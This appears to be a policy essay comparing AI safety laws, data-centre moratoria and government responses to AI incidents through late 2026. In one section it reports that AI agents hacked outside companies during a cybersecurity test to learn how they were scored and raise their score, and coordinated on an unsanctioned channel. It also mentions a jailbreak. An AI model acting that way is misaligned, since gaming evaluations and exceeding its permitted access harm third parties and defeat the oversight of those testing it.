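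AI also differs from these technologies in scale and speed. The American government spent less than 0.1% of one year's GDP on its supersonic airliner in total, while data-centre operators expected to invest roughly 2% of GDP in 2026 alone. Governments took 13 years from the first warning about CFCs to agree the Montreal Protocol, and Americans took half a century to correct their mistake about leaded petrol. If Amodei's forecast about AI agents is right, governments may now have a year or less to act.

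## AI safety laws and data-centre halts compared

Since 2024 American officials have had to decide on both laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe and halts to building data centres, sometimes within months of each other. Residents blame data centres for higher electricity bills, noise and heavy water use. The halts mostly passed and the catastrophe laws mostly failed, as we would expect if officials respond to harms that voters can see and ignore speculative ones. The exceptions depend more on what each measure would have cost than on the danger it addressed.

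### California's vetoed bill and its successor

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Besides the safety plans and shutdown controls described earlier, it would have required yearly outside audits. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, so it could have kept a finished model off the market.

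Opponents of the bill warned mostly of economic harm. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that it could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress should set such rules instead. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared it would harm open models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developers might be liable for what other people did with them. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving away. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

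Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. At a technology conference earlier that month, he had contrasted "demonstrable" risks with hypothetical ones and said, "I can't solve for everything." He signed several bills against deepfakes in the same weeks.

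Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It drops SB 1047's shutdown controls, compulsory audits and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for repeat violations.

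Newsom's main criticism of SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest developers. He signed SB 53 with the same limit, so that objection probably did not decide his earlier veto. By 2025, experts he appointed after the veto, including Fei-Fei Li, had recommended disclosure and incident reports. Leading companies were already voluntarily publishing frameworks similar to those in SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. It therefore required little that companies were not already doing.

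Newsom's decisions on other AI bills fit the same explanation.

| California bill | Main danger | Could it have kept a product off the market? | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophe | Yes, a frontier model | Vetoed |
| AB 2286 (2024) | Crashes and lost driving jobs | Yes, trucks without a human on board | Vetoed |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Harm to children | Yes, many companion chatbots for children | Vetoed |
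| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophe | No | Signed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Suicide and harm to children | No | Signed |

SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to adopt procedures for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children such chatbots if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm. In vetoing it, Newsom wrote that it might lead to a total ban for minors. For both chatbot harms to teenagers and catastrophic risks such as engineered viruses, Newsom accepted duties to plan and report but refused the bill that could have taken a product off the market. This comparison covers only five bills and one governor, and a different choice of bills might show a less consistent pattern.

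### Competitiveness in Paris and Brussels

The international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 had dropped "safety" from their title by the Paris meeting in February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. U.S. Vice President J.D. Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that restricting development would unfairly help incumbents and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". About 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain's government said the text lacked practical clarity and did too little on national security, so its refusal is weak evidence of hostility to safety rules.

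In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act. It said the technical standards companies needed were late, and presented the delay as part of a package that would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates. Rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The same deal added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

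The postponement shows that near-term harms do not always get better treatment. The EU delayed rules meant to protect people such as rejected job applicants and borrowers, whose harms are about as concrete as any that AI regulation addresses. It did not delay frontier developers' duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which began in August 2025, or the Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026. Cost explains the difference better than the type of harm does. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, whereas the frontier duties fall on a small number of companies, most of them American, so European governments had less to lose from regulating them.

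### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause to fit the Senate's budget rules. His version would have required states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal AI funding to suspend their AI restrictions for the same ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* called this a voluntary "temporary pause" and warned that a patchwork of state laws could let China take the lead from America. Critics thought the wording also endangered older and much larger grants for rural broadband.

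Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the opposition at the end. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. Blackburn first negotiated a five-year version of the clause with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but then abandoned it, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had already objected. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he would lose.

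Polls suggest that these arguments appealed to the public. In surveys that Public Citizen collected, nearly three in five likely voters in May 2025, including half of Republicans, opposed a halt to state AI regulation. When asked about protecting children's safety and privacy online, 81% of respondents said Congress should not stop states from making their own laws.

The Senate vote is some of the best evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' plan to begin with everyday harms. Few senators were thinking about extinction, but by defending laws that protect children and singers, they also kept states free to pass laws like SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and data-centre infrastructure.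 However, the senators voted only to let states decide, not to restrict AI themselves, and states have mostly used that freedom to pass laws on disclosure and child safety.

### Where officials have stopped data centres

Halts to data-centre building have spread much faster than AI safety laws. Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. That total includes ordinary regulations. ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) bases its figure on towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban. A Bipartisan Policy Center report published in late July, and described by S&P Global, found only 54 local moratoria. Growth since then cannot explain the whole gap, so the Center probably used a stricter definition.

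Local data-centre halts usually last 6 to 12 months and give officials time to write permanent rules, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an inventory that runs to April 2026. Many of those adopted in 2025 must therefore have expired or been renewed. Groton, Connecticut, permanently banned larger sites after a one-year halt, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its halt in November until June 2027.

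States have been slower to act. In March 2026 MultiState counted 14 moratorium bills in 11 states, none of which had passed a chamber. By late July at least 15 states had considered a halt.

| State | Proposed or actual halt | Position in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | No permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it in April |
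| New York | One-year pause on permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | In force by executive order since July; a separate bill is on its way to the governor |
| Texas | No grid connections or environmental permits until an audit is complete | Ordered in August and September; critics dispute whether regulators complied |
| Georgia | No local permits until December 2028 | Introduced but not passed as of June |
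| Virginia | Moratoria on new sites | Lawmakers proposed them in October |
| Washington | Campaigners want a halt | Governor backed tighter regulation in December |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project with strong local support, according to Brookings. Uptime Institute, a data-centre industry body, describes the project, in the town of Jay, as offering jobs to a struggling community. In this case, the halt would have caused the concrete economic harm.

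New York's legislature passed a one-year data-centre moratorium in June by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Before the bill reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered her own pause on 14 July, citing rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). Her order applies only to permit applications that were incomplete (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*). In December legislators were still pressing her to sign the stricter bill (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). The pause cost the state little because, as Izaguirre (2026) notes in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, it had hardly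 any large sites.

Hochul had been more lenient with frontier developers. In December 2025 she signed New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after getting legislators to agree to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

Low economic cost is a weaker explanation for Texas, which has one of the largest concentrations of planned data centres in the country. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said in November 2025 that he wanted Texas to be an "epicenter of AI development". In June 2026 he told regulators to make data centres pay for the power lines and other equipment they need. In August he ordered an audit of their electricity and water use, ownership and tax breaks before any project could connect to the grid, and in September he paused approval of their environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) connects this reversal to anger in Texas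 communities before Abbott's November re-election bid. His Democratic opponent was calling for a full moratorium, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*.

Texas's August order to pause data-centre approvals may be weaker than it sounds. It could delay about 300 large projects, but many others are not covered (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Governor Abbott issued it (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency replied that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

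Elsewhere officials have mostly preferred rules to halts. Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, reports that Washington's governor chose regulation in December while campaigners pushed for a moratorium. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, moratoriums were still only proposals by October, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Virginia relies on data-centre taxes to pay for schools and emergency services, and Uptime Institute warns that residents' property taxes could rise if operators left. In a less visible change affecting far more states, the share of data-centre bills offering new or larger incentives fell from 32% to 11% in a year, according to Bernard (2026) in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*.

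### What residents want, and what happens to their bills

Local officials give practical reasons for these halts. Memphis listed several, including demand for electricity and water, backup generators, noise, traffic and air quality. Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models at a large site in the city, but none of the effects that Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* concern what those models might do. The city council split 6 to 6 on an 18-month moratorium, which failed, and then passed a 135-day one by 7 to 5. Boise, Idaho, halted "mega data centers" in November although nobody had applied to build one. A government will evidently act before a harm has occurred if it gives up almost nothing by doing so.

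These measures are popular, as the November ballot results suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. By the summer, 44% were strongly opposed and 5% strongly in favour. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39% to 54%. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered is unlikely to explain the shift.

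Annenberg's other results suggest that anger about data centres has not made people more worried about AI itself. The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government was regulating AI too little went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points over the same four months, with no clear sign of the wider demand for safeguards that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, though four months is too short to rule it out.

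The effect of AI on electricity prices is also less certain than the political debate suggests. Ryan Wiser and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Power companies have large fixed costs, such as poles and wires, and can spread them over more sales when demand grows. But when the grid runs short of spare capacity, new customers push up the price everyone pays.

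A shortage has already raised costs on PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available at peak demand. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for the year from June 2025. The data centres' share is about $140 per person, though businesses and the data centres pay part of it. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were then covering the costs of serving them, but that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

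Residents in some regions therefore have good reason to worry about their bills, but a local halt is a poor way to lower them. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that a data centre in one town can raise bills across the whole area its power company serves. A council can keep out the noise and water use by refusing a site, but its residents may still pay for the power lines if the developer builds in the next county. Making data centres pay their own costs, as Abbott first ordered, addresses the bills more directly.

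### How much computing power the halts hold back

Local halts have barely slowed the national building programme. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found that about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres were in areas with a moratorium, but that only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to be late. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The halts tended not to apply to a project's site or permit, or not to coincide with its schedule. The estimate leaves out the Texas pause on environmental permits, which could matter more than all the others.

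If the computing power available for AI doubled every year, having 6% less of it would set companies back by about a month. The delay would be shorter if companies moved projects elsewhere. AI Now Institute describes one project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis.

Size limits leave another gap. The training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example needed 25,000 chips for about four months. With cooling and other equipment, chips of that generation draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, so the site would use about 35 megawatts, below New York's limit of 50 megawatts. A developer could build a new data centre in New York for a training run that large without being covered by the pause.

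A national halt would prevent companies from moving projects between states. The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment, as well as rules to make AI safe. It would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without similar laws, to discourage companies from building abroad. It is the only halt described here whose end depends partly on AI safety. New York's pause ends when the state has studied the effects on the environment and the grid, or after a year, and Texas will resume permits after its audit. People worried about catastrophe would have gained nothing lasting by helping to win those two halts, roughly as Leicht predicted.

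Even the national bill would leave existing sites running. A company that uses a tenth of its computing power for its largest training run could make the next run up to ten times larger without a new building, if it were willing to serve fewer customers for a while. Better training methods would make its models even more capable. But a building halt of several years would slow frontier training considerably, because companies could shift capacity from customers to training only once. A one-year halt might hardly affect the most dangerous models, while making AI more expensive for users.

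### Why job losses have not produced a halt

In Annenberg's surveys, 58% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over ten years, while 38% expected a negative effect on household utility costs. In an Ipsos poll cited by Public Citizen, almost three-quarters of Americans wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI. Yet no American state has halted the development or general use of AI to protect jobs.

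Existing state laws against replacing workers with AI are narrow. New York passed a law in 2024 that protects state employees from being displaced by automated systems. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy and required community colleges to use human instructors, although legislators defended the therapy ban mainly as protection for patients. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to keep human operators in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

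Officials can block a data centre more easily than they can stop job losses from AI. A data centre needs land, power and a permit, so residents know where to object and the council can refuse permission. Employers can buy an AI subscription and hire fewer graduates without asking anyone. The losses are spread over thousands of firms, and it is hard to tell whether AI or a weak economy caused a particular one. Jobs also give officials a reason to oppose halts on data-centre construction, as in Maine, because construction workers are among the first to benefit from a new site.

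Workers have won more by bargaining than by lobbying for laws. Hollywood writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and gained limits on how studios may use AI in scripts. American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024 and later secured a contract that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. Donald Trump, then president-elect, supported them, writing that the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it caused to workers. The dockworkers could quickly and visibly harm the whole economy by striking, which most office workers whose jobs AI threatens cannot do.

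## How governments responded after the AI incidents of 2026

When governments declined to pause AI in 2023, no AI system had broken into another company's computers on its own initiative, and the heads of the leading laboratories were not asking to be slowed down. By mid-September 2026, an AI system had done so and the laboratory heads were asking for a slowdown. Any officials who had been waiting for an accident or a warning from the industry now had both. President Trump still refused to pause AI, but his administration had ordered two frontier models off the market in June, and in December a Democratic senator from a swing state called for a pause on national security grounds.

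### Anthropic's June proposal and its critics

On 4 June Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI might soon design and train its own successors, which they called recursive self-improvement. Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems. Staff still chose which problems to work on, but Claude was improving at that too. Favaro and Clark asked Claude what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

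Favaro and Clark wanted the world "to have the option" of a pause, but did not call for one. They wrote that a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what starts the pause and what ends it. They thought compliance would be harder to check than it is for missiles, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a silo. Anthropic expected to pause if such checks existed and its rivals stopped too. It thought that stopping alone would mostly change which company was ahead.

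Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that Anthropic's warning was not a genuine call to slow down, and that a slowdown was "literally impossible" because Elon Musk would never agree to one. The magazine also noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Musk endorsed a slower pace in September, which weakens Giansiracusa's example, although endorsing one on social media required no sacrifice from him.

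The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, had a simpler plan in which the laboratory with the best model would stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else use it. This was meant to keep the frontier from advancing, but it probably would advance, because other laboratories could use the model to overtake the leader. Howard, who did not want a slowdown himself, was making the fair criticism that Anthropic could act on its own warning without waiting for a treaty. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations criticized Anthropic from the other side, arguing that it had understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it.

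### The White House takes two models off the market

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. Later that month his administration banned Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks. According to *AI #173*, Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak of Fable, a way around its safeguards. Officials called Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model. The White House then imposed export controls on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic's staff flew to Washington to negotiate.

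According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), the government had to use export law because the United States has no AI safety law. OpenAI later agreed to a controlled release of its model GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the result effectively a secret licensing system that exempts Chinese models anyone can download.

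The June ban is hard to square with the view that incentives decide these matters, because the government imposed it while AI investment was booming, China was still training models and Anthropic objected. But the ban was far smaller than a pause. It covered two Anthropic models for two weeks, the company could go on training, and the feared harm was specific, that someone would use the models to attack computers. The ban does show that Washington was willing to hurt a leading AI company at short notice. Export law would be much harder to use against training, since a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there has not obviously exported anything.

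### The July break-in and the employees' letter

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, during a cybersecurity test. Their goal was a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

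Anthropic disclosed that month that its own models had also hacked outside sites. Both companies voluntarily paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards and thought they had dealt with the immediate fault.

Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stanciuc counts 1,134 signatories. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August, including Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

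The employees warned that AI's capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that became necessary. Like Favaro and Clark, they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They also did not define the tools, so an official who fully agreed with the letter in August would have had no bill to support or order to sign.

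The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline explains why employees of competing companies wrote to the government. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but whatever the others do, each gains by continuing, so they all continue. A government can change that by making every company slow down.

### A resignation and an essay

In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned and accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

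Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, and hardly anyone outside the field had noticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon's departure drew wide attention because the break-in and a run of scientific breakthroughs by AI had already made outsiders uneasy. Lambert wrote within days of the departure and had no measurements, but the explanation is plausible. It also fits the August focus groups, in which most people had not heard of the break-in.

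Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with him on social media the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also signalled agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, which only the government could grant, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking competition law.

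### The refusals

Reporters asked Trump about the essay on 13 September at his resort in Ireland, and he replied, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He said "we can put guardrails" on the technology but wanted to keep the American lead over China. The next day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. Huang also thinks the risks are overblown. Trump wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

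Trump also asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks thought the rules would instead protect Anthropic. Rules might ruin some companies and shelter others, but neither man argued that. Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, saying that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). He said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

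Sacks also made a better argument. He supported the companies' decision to slow down if they found their unreleased models frightening, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products helped cause a damaging cyberattack. The July halts show that a company can stop by itself, but a company that stops for long loses ground, and companies that agree to stop together need the waiver.

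Liability gives AI companies a reason to be careful without a new regulator. State attorneys general opened investigations into the Hugging Face attack, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). But a court cannot collect more than a company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion. Lawsuits may therefore deter break-ins like the one in July, but they give companies too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

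Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given a different reason on 8 September, four days before the essay: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Unlike Trump's dismissal of the danger, Bessent's reason depends on whether China would pause, which diplomats could try to find out.

### Congress and the White House meeting

House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to Trump. Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Alarm about extinction was at its height, but by 28 September the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one about household electricity costs, as News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports.

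On 29 September Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with the heads of the AI companies, including Amodei and Huang. Trump and the executives then signed the voluntary accord, officially called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to a bill.

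Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate that day for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with power to set binding technical standards. The bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected.

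A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so we can't tell from this how a vote would have gone. Cruz thought the bill gave the board too much power, wanted a role for independent judges, and argued that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. But he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, had opened an investigation into OpenAI and called for mandatory testing before release.

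Two weeks earlier, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Warner had said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". The break-in had evidently not been such a moment. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that any warning would be enough, since Congress had failed to pass a budget. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" he asked. A bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has also stalled repeatedly, so some of the inaction on AI reflects Congress's difficulty passing anything and is weak evidence of what its members think of the risk.

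### China's terms

Bessent was guessing when he claimed that China would not pause, and the Chinese government had begun to set out conditions for talks. At the launch of a new international AI organisation, President Xi Jinping had called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Around the start of September, the state broadcaster, China Central Television, published a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms for talks with Washington. First, the two sides should separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Second, any rules had to bind American companies equally, and the United States should begin by investigating its own laboratories and submitting them to outside audits.

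The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States has already mostly met the second condition, because states are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits. Beijing might reasonably disagree, since those audits do not begin until 2028 and the federal arrangement for reviewing models is secret. The think tank also suggests that the Communist Party fears a rogue American model more than a Chinese one. That would explain why Beijing wants American laboratories controlled, but it would not show that Beijing wants to slow its own.

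Before Xi's planned visit in late September, American officials reportedly suggested that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks by AI. They do not appear to have offered to pause if China did. Under the test set out earlier, a government that refused a pause only because of its rival would have made that offer. Neither country has adopted a pause since then, and Bessent's claim remains untested.

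### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was newly prominent, and candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

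David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that people who voted against data centres want a pause on AI itself, and that governments should target the chips. The ballot results cannot confirm his claim about voters, because someone who fears superintelligence and someone who dislikes data centre noise would have voted the same way. The Annenberg surveys count against it, because opposition to local data centres grew without a matching rise in worry about AI itself. But those surveys ended before Coxon resigned, and opinion may have changed in the autumn.

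### Proposals after the election

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a point where it improves itself without human direction, which is close to what Favaro and Clark had written in June. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, but Burnham did not propose to stop anyone from building a self-improving system. He indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He may be right that a national law would achieve little alone, but he has made British action wait for the G20, whose members include the United States and China, the governments least likely to agree.

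In Washington, Bernie Sanders declared a national emergency over AI and renewed the call for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Then on 6 December, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models. She also wants to stop the construction of new data centres and the sale of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her plan includes an "AI Bill of Rights" (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*).

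Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, presents all this as a matter of national security. This lets her answer the objection about China directly, because a country that pauses at home while selling its rival the best chips would be helping the rival catch up. The two halts would hurt Nvidia especially, both at home and abroad. Her model for supervising AI is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the plan. In 1946 the government owned the country's nuclear material and facilities, so the committee oversaw a public monopoly, whereas private companies own frontier AI and would fight to keep it.

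Slotkin's announcement is also evidence against Leicht's prediction in the spring that moderates would gain by denouncing a pause. She is usually counted as a moderate, and Trump won her state in 2024. However, she is only one senator, and as recently as August possible presidential candidates in her party were avoiding the question.

Other members of Congress want something milder. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican are starting a House caucus on AI safety. One of the Democrats, George Whitesides, calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice". Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, expects little from Congress because the industry funds campaigns: "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it".

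| Measure (2026) | Legally binding? | Would it stop frontier training? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes | No, it stopped their release | Lifted after about two weeks |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Yes | Yes, until a regulator is running | Not passed |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | No | No | Signed on 29 September |
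| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Yes | No, but the board would see models 45 days before release | Blocked by Cruz |
| Burnham's Manchester Compact | Probably not | No | Britain will seek it in 2027 |
| Slotkin's plan | If Congress passes it | Yes, for the most advanced models | Just announced |

Amodei wrote on X that he would accept a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, but he thought this unlikely. He proposed instead that democracies slow down under strong regulation while limiting chip exports, improving security at their laboratories and cracking down on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). The aim was to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies".

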